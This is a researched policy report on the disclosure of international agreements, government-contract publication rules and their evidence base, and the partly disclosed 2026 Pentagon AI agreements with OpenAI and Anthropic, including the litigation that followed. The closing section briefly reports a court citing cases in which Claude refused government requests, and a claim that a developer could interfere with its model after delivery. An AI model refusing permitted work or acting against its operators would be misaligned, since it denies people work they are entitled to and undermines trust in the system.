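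Reports were often late as well. Between 2006 and 2013, about 40 percent of the agreements in the department's own records were marked as reported late. In 1988–89 and again in 2005–07, Congress barred the use of federal money to carry out agreements that were reported late. Hollis, who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, recalls that these bans were unpleasant for its lawyers but didn't secure proper oversight. He thinks the underlying problem is that officials advance their careers by negotiating agreements and get little credit for the paperwork of reporting them.

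As with Article 102, missing the deadline or otherwise departing from the reporting procedures doesn't affect an agreement's legal validity, according to a copy of the State Department's regulation on the website CustomsMobile.

| Rule | Consequence of failing to register or report | What the parties can still do |
|---|---|---|
| League Covenant, Article 18 | The treaty is not binding, on a literal reading | Keep their promises voluntarily |
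| UN Charter, Article 102 | No party may invoke the treaty before a UN organ | Treat it as binding, retaliate against a breach or use a court outside the UN |
| Case-Zablocki Act | None for validity; in some years, no federal money to carry out late-reported agreements | Treat the agreement as binding |

### The reform of 2022

Congress amended the Act in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023. The State Department now has to submit monthly reports that cover each agreement twice, once after it is final and again after it takes effect, and explain the legal authority for it. The department also has to publish most texts on its website within 120 days after they take effect.

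The largest change was to include some non-binding instruments. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) sets out two conditions for inclusion. The other party must be a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity, including a "non-state actor". The instrument must also either be one that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or be the subject of a written request from the chair or ranking member of either foreign affairs committee. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate committee used this power to request the government's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and Congress received the text the following month.

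The reform leaves out non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This gap could be very large. In response to a lawsuit by Hathaway and her colleagues, the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can’t Police Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*.

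The reform also doesn't clearly require officials to write down non-binding agreements made orally, although the Act does require this for binding ones.

GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) is the first official audit of the new rules. The State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, and 90 of them were late. Using a sample, the auditors estimated the following for the texts that the department had to publish:

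| | Published | Published within 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreements | 77% | 38% |
| Non-binding instruments | 100% | 78% |
| All | 86% | 53% |

This is a clear improvement on the 31 percent that Hathaway and colleagues found in the main public database. But for several years from 2006, the department also ran a second website, which contained 88 percent of the agreements it had reported. The reform may therefore have restored a level of openness that the department had previously reached and then abandoned.

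The perfect score for non-binding instruments is weak evidence of full disclosure, because GAO checked only what agencies had submitted. The department sends agencies a monthly request, but they need to reply only if they have something to report. The treaty office also checks that everyone involved in making an instrument agrees that it can be public. An agency could keep an instrument secret by not reporting it, and GAO's figures would not include it. When GAO recommended asking agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything, the department refused.

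Publication then got worse, at least for a time. According to Anderson (2026), in *Why We’re Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*, the department abruptly stopped posting agreements in July 2025, during large staff cuts, and resumed only sporadically. Anderson is a senior editor at Lawfare, whose parent organisation sued the department on 6 March 2026, so this account comes from the plaintiff's side. The Congressional Research Service found in September that the department had posted its statements of legal authority for every month through July 2026. The lawsuit may have prompted the department to catch up, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

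On 31 August the judge let most of the case go ahead. He reasoned that when the government withholds information a statute requires it to publish, that alone can injure someone who wants to read it. Some courts require more, such as proof that not having the information caused harm. If the ruling stands, outsiders will be able to sue to enforce the Act, which they can't do under Article 102. Such suits would work best for agreements they know about from other sources, which may explain why Anderson asks readers to send in any they can't find on the department's website.

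### Why a company's agreement stays outside

None of these registers would contain the hypothetical testing agreement, in which an American developer promises its own government 30 days of access, because the parties to a treaty must be states or international organisations. The main precedent is the International Court's 1952 decision in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.*

In 1933 Iran granted a British oil company a new concession, after a dispute between the British and Iranian governments had gone to the League's Council. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain sued. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for certain disputes about treaties, so Britain argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and an agreement between the two governments. The Court held that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, and that Britain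 was not a party to it.

The British government had been deeply involved in the dispute that led to the concession, but that didn't make the contract a treaty. The case for treating an agreement between CAISI and a developer as a treaty is weaker, even if British testers join the evaluation.

The amended Case-Zablocki Act comes slightly closer to covering agreements with AI developers, because a "non-state actor" could be a foreign company. A non-binding memorandum between the Commerce Department and a French developer might have to be reported if it mattered enough to foreign policy. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so their memoranda fall outside the definition. Google DeepMind is harder to classify because it is based in London but belongs to an American company. Whether its agreement with CAISI is covered could depend on which legal entity signed it.

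An AI arrangement between governments has a better chance of becoming public. The State Department has already reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI as a non-binding instrument. In April 2024, the American and British governments signed a memorandum on testing AI models together. A similar memorandum today would have to be reported if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if a senior member of either committee asked for it. But if American intelligence agencies made it with their British counterparts under their own authority, it would be exempt.

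Even if published, a memorandum of this kind would contain only what the two governments had promised each other. It might reveal that they share test results, but the developer's promise of 30 days' access, and any understanding about which models count as "major", would be in the developer's separate agreement with each government. Microsoft's agreements with CAISI and the British institute have this structure. It keeps both texts out of every treaty register, though there is no sign that anyone chose it to avoid disclosure. A disclosure rule for such agreements would have to come from the law on government contracts, where some countries apply a sanction like the League's and treat a contract as ineffective until it is published.

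## What happens when contracts with companies must be published

Slovakia has applied such a sanction since 2011, and the Czech Republic since 2017. Other governments have not gone that far but have made data on their contracts easier to use, and more than fifty countries have promised to publish their contracts with oil, gas and mining companies. This evidence is closer to AI agreements than the record of treaties is, because one party is a company that wants something from a government. But researchers have mostly measured how many companies bid and what the government paid, and know much less about whether suppliers are more likely to keep promises that the public can read.

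### Contracts that don't count until they are online

In Slovakia, a contract between a public body and a company generally takes effect only once its text is online. If three months pass without publication, the law treats the contract as never concluded. A supplier that sells a ministry €500,000 of software can't use the contract to enforce payment until it appears online, so the supplier has its own reason to check that the ministry has posted it. The League of Nations had a formally similar sanction for unregistered treaties, but states with a secret pact often preferred secrecy to enforceability, whereas most suppliers care more about being paid.

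Slovakia's central authorities published more than 780,000 contracts between 2011 and 2014, and municipalities over a million more, according to the Center for Global Development's *Learning from Slovakia's Experience of Contract Publication* (2015). The Open Society Foundations report 54,000 visits a month to the central database, roughly three for each newly published contract, so many contracts probably had no outside reader. The foundations also report that the mainstream media ran over 25 percent more stories about procurement than before. Almost half of the published contracts had only nominal value, including amendments, framework agreements and barter deals. These are worth publishing too, since an amendment with no price can still change the parties' obligations.

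Slovak authorities can withhold some personal data and business strategies. The law firm Schoenherr complained early on that a proposed amendment still didn't specify which business secrets were exempt. Officials also found the volume of paperwork hard to manage. The Slovak Spectator (2011) reported that from 1 May 2011, four months after the publication rule began, a temporary directive limited it to contracts over €1,000 for local and regional authorities and €3,000 or more for other institutions. This exemption evidently didn't last, because the Open Society Foundations later said the register had no minimum value.

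The Czech Republic copied the basic idea in Act 340/2015. Its register covers contracts worth more than 50,000 Czech crowns (roughly €2,000) that the state and certain other public bodies have signed since 1 July 2016. For the first year, failure to publish a contract did not affect it. Since 1 July 2017, new contracts have taken effect only on publication, and Clifford Chance's *Register of Contracts* (2017) explains that the law treats undisclosed ones as invalid from the outset. Wolf Theiss' *New contract registration in the Czech Republic* says that the parties have three months to publish and may redact information such as trade secrets and national security material.

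The Czech rule soon came under pressure too. The Senate discussed an amendment on 20 July 2017, less than three weeks after the sanction began (Mondaq (2017)). The version that became law exempted the ordinary business contracts of many publicly owned companies that operate commercially. The Act also exempts technical drawings and models, and contracts about the work of the intelligence services.

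Voiding unpublished agreements works as a sanction only when at least one party needs the agreement to be enforceable, so a rule like this in the United States would affect the two hypothetical AI agreements very differently. The developer in the military agreement stands to earn up to $200 million, so it would want the contract in the register. But the technical annex would probably be exempt, and officials could try to redact the clause on forbidden uses as national security material. The testing agreement involves no payment, and if it is a memorandum that creates no legal duty, voiding it would take nothing from either side.

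### Did Slovak procurement become more competitive?

Researchers often use the share of tenders that attract only one offer, known as *single bidding*, as an indirect measure of corruption risk in a procurement system. A lone bidder has no competitor to undercut its price, and officials may have written the requirements so that only a favoured company could meet them.

In Slovakia the share of tenders with a single bidder fell from over half to less than a third, according to the Open Society Foundations. Open Data's Impact, a collection of case studies, says the reforms appear to have had a dramatic effect on corruption. But the drop in single-bidder tenders is a before-and-after comparison, which can't separate the effect of publishing contracts from that of other changes Slovakia made at about the same time. Open Contracting Partnership's *Open Contracting in the Slovak Republic* lists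 two of these changes, the introduction of electronic procurement and of reverse auctions, in which suppliers compete by lowering their prices. Either could have attracted more bids even if contracts had stayed secret.

Adam, Fazekas and Tóth (2020), in *Measuring the benefits of open contracting*, made a more careful comparison by matching Slovak contracts from the year before the rule with similar ones from the year after, using characteristics such as value, sector and type of buyer. They used two samples because the government had also changed which buyers and contract sizes the rules covered. The broad sample left out only untypical contracts. The narrow sample also left out contracts that these changes might have affected, which made the two years more comparable but the sample smaller.

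| Outcome in the year after the rule | Broad sample | Narrow sample |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts with a single bidder | No significant change | Down 19 percentage points |
| Average number of bids per contract | Up by one | Up by two |
| Use of non-open procedures | Significant fall | No significant change |
| Final price as a share of the estimated price | Down 1.9 percentage points | No significant change |

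Both samples show more bids per contract, but all their other results differ. The evidence that publication lowered prices is especially weak, since the small fall in prices disappears in the more comparable sample. Adam and colleagues warn against treating even the large changes as effects of publication. The people they interviewed attributed part of the improvement to new staff, other regulations and a shift in priorities, and there was also a change of government.

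The same researchers studied new data portals in Mexico and Paraguay, which mainly made existing information easier to use. Across all three countries they found no consistent short-term effect. Some results worsened, such as Mexico's share of single-bidder contracts, which rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. However, the Mexican comparison covered only three months before and three months after the change, and federal elections fell around the same time. A year may be too short for journalists and watchdogs to learn to use the data, so the Slovak study is better evidence against a large, immediate effect than against a gradual one.

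### Before the award and after it

A government can publish information when it invites bids or after it has chosen a supplier. Open Contracting Partnership's *Greater transparency in calls for tenders could save Europe billions* (2017) explains that companies need to know what the government wants and how it will choose before the award, while information published afterward lets the public learn who won and on what terms. The Slovak and Czech registers mainly provide information published after the award.

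Bauhr and colleagues (2020), in *Lights on the shadows of public procurement*, tested disclosure before and after the award on a large set of European government contracts. They measured corruption risk by whether a tender attracted only one bid. Publishing more information went with substantially lower risk, and disclosure before the award accounted for most of the effect. They suggest this is because rival bidders are well placed to monitor a tender while it is still running, and have a financial reason to complain if they spot a rigged requirement. The main weakness is that a well-run agency may both fill in its notices carefully and attract more bidders, so missing information may be a symptom of bad management rather than the cause of single bidding.

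The best evidence on publishing information after a contract is awarded comes from *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement* (Duguay, Rauter and Samuels, 2023). The European Union already published notices of larger contracts in a database called TED, but contracts below its size thresholds didn't have to appear there. In July 2015 it made the historical notices available for bulk download, which let journalists and researchers compare thousands of contracts at once. The paper compares how the larger and smaller contracts changed after that. Both groups faced the same economy, so a change that affected only the larger contracts probably came from the data release.

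After the release, officials became more likely to award the larger contracts through open bidding. Duguay and colleagues found signs that this happened because NGOs and investigative journalists scrutinized contracts more and national regulators learned from the data. But the same contracts became more likely to need costly modifications later.

Sanchez-Graells, in *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*, gives figures from a 2019 working version of the study, which may differ from the published ones. Contract values fell by about 8 percent, and officials were 8.7 percentage points more likely to choose a new supplier. Contracts were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be modified later. Officials also became 38 percent more likely to award a contract on price alone, and these contracts performed worse, especially on complex projects.

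An official may know that a supplier does good work but find this hard to prove to a journalist, whereas anyone can see which bid was cheapest. Scrutiny therefore gives the official a reason to pick the cheapest bid. Similarly, newer members at the Federal Reserve took fewer risks in debate once they expected others to read the transcripts. The procurement study uses data that public bodies enter in TED themselves, and Sanchez-Graells points out that the entries contain many gaps and errors. Modifications are also an imperfect sign of failure, because some are sensible responses to new circumstances.

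Two randomised trials in Uganda cast doubt on whether publishing more information is enough by itself. In one, Colonnelli and colleagues (2024), working with the country's procurement agency, gave firms direct and timely information about government tenders for two years, but the firms did not take part more often. In the other, they gave firms information from anti-corruption audits and other firms' views of how honest particular public bodies were. These firms submitted more bids and won more contracts. Firms seem to have stayed away more because they believed the contest was rigged than because they did not know about the tenders. However, the trials measured only how bidders responded to information, so they do not show how officials behave when the public can read their contracts.

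### Oil, gas and mining

An extraction contract can bind a country for decades, and only a few companies may be able to do the work, so the sector is a better comparison for frontier AI than most public procurement. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) brings together governments, companies and campaign groups. Countries join it voluntarily, but Requirement 2.4 of its standard obliges those that do to disclose in full any contract or licence they grant, enter into or amend from 1 January 2021 (EITI, 2022).

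Pitman and Menard, in *Unfinished Business*, surveyed all 57 participating countries about two years after the requirement took effect. Ten were disclosing well in every sector assessed, and another nine in either mining or oil and gas but not both. Twenty-one were disclosing only partially, and 17 had disclosed nothing. The share that had deliberately published at least one contract rose from 57 percent in 2017 to 70 percent in 2020, where it remained in 2023. Most of the progress therefore came before the requirement took effect, although some countries may have acted early, since EITI had adopted it in 2019. EITI's *Unlocking progress* reports that 41 of 55 countries had published at least one contract by October 2024, and that 15 countries named political will as a major obstacle.

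Even these counts are uncertain, because few countries say how many contracts exist. EITI requires a list of active contracts, but only ten countries had produced one, and some of those lists were incomplete. Guyana listed only the contracts it had already published, so its disclosure would look complete even if others were missing. Pitman and Menard could confirm that all contracts since 2021 were public in just three countries. GAO's audit of the State Department had the same limitation. A good list can help close the gaps it reveals. Senegal's list marked which documents were still missing, and its local EITI group worked through them until nearly everything was public.

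Most countries also published only the main contract and the annexes physically attached to it. They did not regularly publish amendments, and few were clear about what counted as an annex. A reader could therefore see the original tax rate without knowing that the parties had since changed it. Readers could misread an AI agreement just as easily if its use restrictions depended on a later amendment.

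It is harder to tell whether disclosure improved the terms. Pitman and Menard argue that negotiators draft more carefully when they expect the public to read the contract. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing similar contracts that negotiators did and didn't expect to be published. The evidence so far is mostly individual cases.

In 2017, after repeated public demands, Guyana's government published its contract with ExxonMobil for a huge offshore oil field. EITI reports that publication led to open analysis of the terms and calls to renegotiate them. The government declined to reopen the contract, but in 2023 it issued a new model contract for other offshore areas with a royalty of 10 percent, compared with 2 percent in the ExxonMobil deal. Criticism of the published terms may have contributed to the higher royalty, but Guyana was by then a proven oil producer and could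 have asked for more anyway.

EITI says disclosure enabled scrutiny of SICOMINES, a deal in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which Chinese companies finance infrastructure in return for minerals, and that this scrutiny contributed to a renegotiation in 2024. The country's state auditor had also attacked the deal in 2023, which it could have done without publication. Still, a government finds it harder to ignore an auditor's criticism when journalists can read the disputed clauses.

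An example from Armenia bears more directly on whether companies keep their promises. Local authorities reported that the published contracts let them review and track companies' social obligations. A mining company's promise to a town is much easier to monitor than a promise about a closed testing laboratory, because residents can see whether the town has received anything.

The sector also offers some evidence on whether companies refuse to sign contracts that must be published. In 2011 the oil company Kosmos Energy published its Ghanaian contracts in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. NRGI's *Improving Contract Transparency in Ghana's Petroleum Sector* (2018) concludes from early disclosures like this one that publication did not hurt investment. Evidence from a couple of companies can't establish that, and NRGI campaigns for disclosure. But EITI found in 2023 that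 43 of the 59 supporting companies it assessed publicly backed contract disclosure, which also suggests that publication doesn't deter companies. This evidence may apply less to AI developers, which can decline to sign a voluntary testing agreement if they dislike its terms. Oil companies have to go where the oil is, so they may be unable to avoid a publication rule they dislike.

### When published prices went up

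The Danish market for ready-mixed concrete shows that publication can benefit sellers rather than buyers. List prices were public, but builders negotiated confidential discounts that averaged about a quarter or more of the list price. In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish what 18 plants in three regions actually charged for two grades of concrete, hoping that builders would use the figures to shop around.

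Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices instead rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent. They looked most closely at four plants around Aarhus, Denmark. The plants' prices at first differed from the local average by as much as 30 percent, but by the end of the period they were within about 2 to 4 percent of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

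The likely explanation is that secret discounts had kept the plants competing. Suppose a plant earns 10 units a month while every plant charges a high price. If it offers a secret discount, it earns 18 a month until the others notice and cut their own prices, and 5 a month after that. Over two years, the plant earns 240 by keeping its price high. If the others need a year to notice a discount, it earns (12 × 18) + (12 × 5) = 276 by offering one, so it does. If they notice after three months, it earns only (3 × 18) + (21 × 5) = 159, so it keeps its price high even without an agreement among the plants.

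The authority published its figures about three months late, and the delay evidently wasn't enough to protect competition. In the example, a discount is profitable only if it stays hidden for more than about nine months. The University of Bristol's *Transparency in public procurement is necessary, but not for all to see* proposes delaying the release of procurement data and giving different groups different levels of access, so that a company that breaks with a cartel could profit for longer before its rivals find out.

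The main weakness of Albaek and colleagues' study is that they had no prices from before the scheme or from regions outside it. They therefore tried to rule out other causes of the price rise. Construction was recovering in 1994, but the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy costs hardly moved, and cement became cheaper. The timing also fits, because the authority released its first figures on 8 April 1994 and prices in Aarhus jumped between April and July. The authority formally ended publication in December 1996. The paper also cites two studies that concluded American rail freight rates rose after Congress made railways disclose the terms of their contracts with individual customers. The railway rule is more like a contract register, but the study of concrete prices shows more clearly how prices converged.

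Suppliers whose contracts appear in the Czech register want to hide their unit prices from competitors and other customers, according to an article by the law firm bnt, written five years after the register's sanction took effect. A supplier that gives one ministry a low price may expect every other customer to ask for it.

### A few developers and one dominant buyer

The market for frontier AI looks more like the one in Aarhus than like the average Slovak tender. In 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with four developers, and each agreement has the same price ceiling. These companies will compete again in later negotiations, and a newcomer would need enormous amounts of computing power to join them.

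The findings on single bidding depend on there being companies that could bid but don't. So do most of the lower prices and new suppliers that Duguay and colleagues found. Publishing the Pentagon's agreements would not quickly produce another company able to build a frontier model. It might help smaller firms that adapt or install other companies' models, but those firms' promises matter less here.

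The Danish authority's reason for publishing prices also doesn't apply when one buyer dominates. Danish builders didn't know what their neighbours paid, whereas the Pentagon already knows what it pays each developer. Publishing detailed prices would mostly show each developer what the others charge. That is a good reason to redact or delay them, but not to withhold the total value, which is usually public already, or the clauses on use and testing.

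The findings on poor contract performance partly apply to AI contracts. An official comparing two AI models may know from classified tests that the more expensive one is safer. If outsiders can see only the prices, the official is under pressure to choose the cheaper model. But some of the poor performance in the European data came from switching to unfamiliar suppliers, and few such suppliers are available to the Pentagon.

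Other lessons apply regardless of the number of bidders. The public needs a complete list of agreements to check whether a government is complying with a duty to publish them, and needs the amendments to know the current terms. A narrow rule also encourages evasion. When the World Bank tightened its procurement rules in 2003, buyers made more use of procedures the reform didn't cover. An agency that had to publish its paid AI contracts could similarly move sensitive promises into an unpaid memorandum.

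The Danish case may even support publishing safeguards. A secret exception to a use restriction works much like a secret discount. Suppose two developers both refuse to let the military use their models for a certain purpose, and officials privately offer one of them a larger contract if it makes an exception. If publication let the other developer see the exception at once and match it, the first would gain little by agreeing. Publication could therefore help both developers keep the restriction, just as it helped the concrete plants keep prices high.

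But the concrete plants sold to many separate builders. A dominant buyer could take the weakest published safeguard and tell every other developer to accept it too. Publication would probably make developers' safeguards more alike, but whether they became stronger or weaker would depend on which side had more bargaining power.

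## The partly disclosed Pentagon agreements of 2026

The Pentagon is the dominant buyer of military AI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI accepted such a clause in February but said it had kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to give up its own limits on both, and the government banned its products. The public has learned about these agreements from excerpts OpenAI published, Anthropic's lawsuit and The Intercept's FOIA lawsuit, but still doesn't have a complete signed text.

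### OpenAI's excerpts

On Friday 27 February, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk hours earlier. This label lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had told employees the government was willing to write OpenAI's "red lines" into the contract.

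The next day OpenAI posted *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's name for the Defense Department. The post lists three red lines, which bar the military from using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It quotes only two paragraphs of the contract, so the disclosure is partial.

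The quoted paragraphs are weaker than the red lines. The red line on weapons has no exceptions. The contract allows use "for all lawful purposes" and rules out using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If department policy allowed a drone to choose its own targets in some situation, the red line would forbid using OpenAI's model for it, but the quoted clause would not.

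OpenAI anticipated part of this problem. It wrote in its post that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the contract by loosening its own policy. The contract text it quoted only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but not for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control. Another clause may fix that date, but OpenAI didn't quote one.

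The post also describes protections without quoting the contract language. The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices. OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, including programs called classifiers that flag forbidden uses. Employees with security clearances stay "in the loop", and the company can end the contract if the government breaks it. These measures could matter more than the quoted clauses, because they might let OpenAI detect a breach. But outsiders can't tell how far the contract obliges the Pentagon to accept them.

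OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Readers couldn't check this claim either, and it was easy to misunderstand. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post by thezvi, distinguishes the contract Anthropic signed in 2025, the revised one it refused, and the one OpenAI signed. OpenAI compared its terms with Anthropic's "original contract", so the comparison could be accurate even if OpenAI had signed exactly what Anthropic turned down.

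Many AI researchers and policy experts criticised the deal, according to Fortune (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* explains that Hegseth had just refused to concede these points to Anthropic, so observers suspected that he had given OpenAI a weaker or even ineffective version. Critics told The Intercept (2026) that only the release of the contract would settle the matter, while an OpenAI executive said she wasn't obliged to share its language. One of the sceptics runs a political fundraising group that Anthropic partly funds, so not all of the criticism was disinterested.

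### The added surveillance language

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI published two more sentences. They prohibit the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired" personal data. The earlier wording had mentioned only "private information". As Axios explains, that would have left out location, browsing and financial data that the government can buy from brokers.

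Suppose the military buys phone location data covering millions of Americans. Under the February wording, the department could have argued that data anyone can buy isn't private. Under the March wording, it can't use OpenAI's model to track a particular American through that data. A smaller gap remains, however. If an analyst asks the model for a foreign spy's contacts and the answer includes 200 Americans, the department could say that it hadn't tracked them deliberately. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, also reports doubts about whether anyone could enforce the new terms.

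OpenAI added that the department had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services. The post says that serving them would require a new agreement, whereas Altman spoke of "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to obtain. The contract language that OpenAI quoted doesn't include the department's assurance.

Poulson points out that OpenAI's contract with US Cyber Command was active when the company made this statement. The contract doesn't contradict the assurance, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency. However, it is close to the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, who is now on OpenAI's board, used to run both at once. Someone who relied on the post would not have known that OpenAI already worked for Cyber Command.

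It is also unclear whether the parties signed the new sentences. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the department to add them, but Axios's sources said that nobody had formally signed them yet. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) still repeated that report the next day. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's restrictions, but he listed the three red lines, not the March wording. OpenAI's July national security principles describe its contracts in the same way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The parties probably signed something close to the March sentences, since OpenAI would be taking a large risk by advertising terms it didn't have. But these later statements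 don't show that the wording stayed the same.

### Publication, anger or rivalry

OpenAI got the wording changed within three days of announcing the agreement. This is the clearest case so far of an AI agreement changing soon after part of its text became public, so the cause matters.

The content of the change suggests that publishing the excerpt mattered. The new sentences deal with purchased data, which the excerpt had not covered, and this gap would have been hard to debate without some of the contract's text. Altman said on X that there had been "so much focus on this" that OpenAI wanted to make the point especially clear. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the original language had left too many questions open and that the update addressed them.

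But critics might have raised the same problem without the excerpt. Nolan writes that Anthropic had reportedly sought similar surveillance guarantees, so people following that dispute already knew to ask about them.

Public anger explains the timing better. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* describes employees publicly questioning the deal and users cancelling their ChatGPT accounts. According to Axios, Altman then approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. But the anger had several causes. Less than a day after Altman's announcement, the president announced airstrikes on Iran, which probably made people less comfortable with any military contract.

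The Decoder gives most of the credit to leaks. The New York Times had reported that Altman contacted Michael one day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and that OpenAI accepted "all lawful use". OpenAI's own excerpt already contained nearly the same phrase, so the new information was the timing, which made OpenAI look as if it had pursued a rival's contract while publicly supporting that rival.

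The rivalry made the anger more damaging to OpenAI, because users who disliked the deal could switch to Claude, Anthropic's model, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. The government also had reasons to be flexible. It had just lost one supplier, and Axios reported that the agreement with OpenAI looked shaky too. Giving OpenAI the clause also let the Pentagon present Anthropic as the unreasonable party. A Pentagon official then cited the added language as proof that the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

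Publication therefore seems to have influenced what OpenAI changed, while the anger and the rivalry made it act quickly. One case can't show whether publication alone would have been enough. Many agreements become public when no competitor is ready to take the developer's customers, and most get far less attention. The wording changed, but nobody outside the government can tell whether the military used the models any differently afterwards.

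### What Anthropic's lawsuit revealed

Anthropic sued over the ban, and the government had to give the court the records behind its decision. These include emails in which Michael and Anthropic's Dario Amodei traded draft contract language between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026. The lawsuit exposed part of the negotiating record, which outsiders rarely see even when they can read the final agreement.

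According to the court's account of the undisputed facts, the talks began in autumn 2025 over a new deployment of Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons that act without a human. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

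On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

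The court order also shows that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, recorded risk scores for the instructions it received, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitoring couldn't block anything. Anthropic would therefore have had difficulty detecting a breach, which kept the expected penalty for one low.

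Yet the Pentagon spent months trying to remove the limits. Officials may have expected to follow whatever they signed, or feared that a breach would come out through staff or in court. They may also have objected on principle to a supplier setting terms, since Hegseth told Anthropic that his other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. On any of these explanations, a written limit mattered to the government even though the company couldn't check compliance.

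The order also helps test OpenAI's claim that other developers had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. This was partly true of Anthropic. Its policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and permitted offensive cyber operations, for example. But training had also given Claude Gov some protections, and the two disputed limits had always been in the policy. The court record, which neither OpenAI nor its critics had produced, gave better evidence on this point than the companies' public argument.

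The publicity seems to have made the negotiation harder. Amodei and Michael complained in their emails about the "noise" around the talks, and the government later cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason not to trust it. In private, the department kept pursuing a contract after the designation, writing "we are very close here". This fits the models in which negotiators take harder positions in front of an audience. It could also mean the ban had given the Pentagon more leverage and Anthropic was close to conceding something.

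### The two rulings

Hegseth had used two separate statutes against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had acted without giving it a chance to respond. Officials, she wrote, had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude after delivery, and instead cited a lack of "trust". Lin also found that the company didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

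The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*.

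The statute in the Washington case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send software updates, and that the court also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Henderson dissented. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news story reposted by Formosa Deportiva, quotes her view that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

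The two courts seem to describe Anthropic's restrictions differently. Lin's order treated the limits on surveillance and weapons as contract terms with no technical enforcement, while the Washington majority focused on refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model. Both can be correct, because a contract can forbid some uses while the model tends to refuse others.

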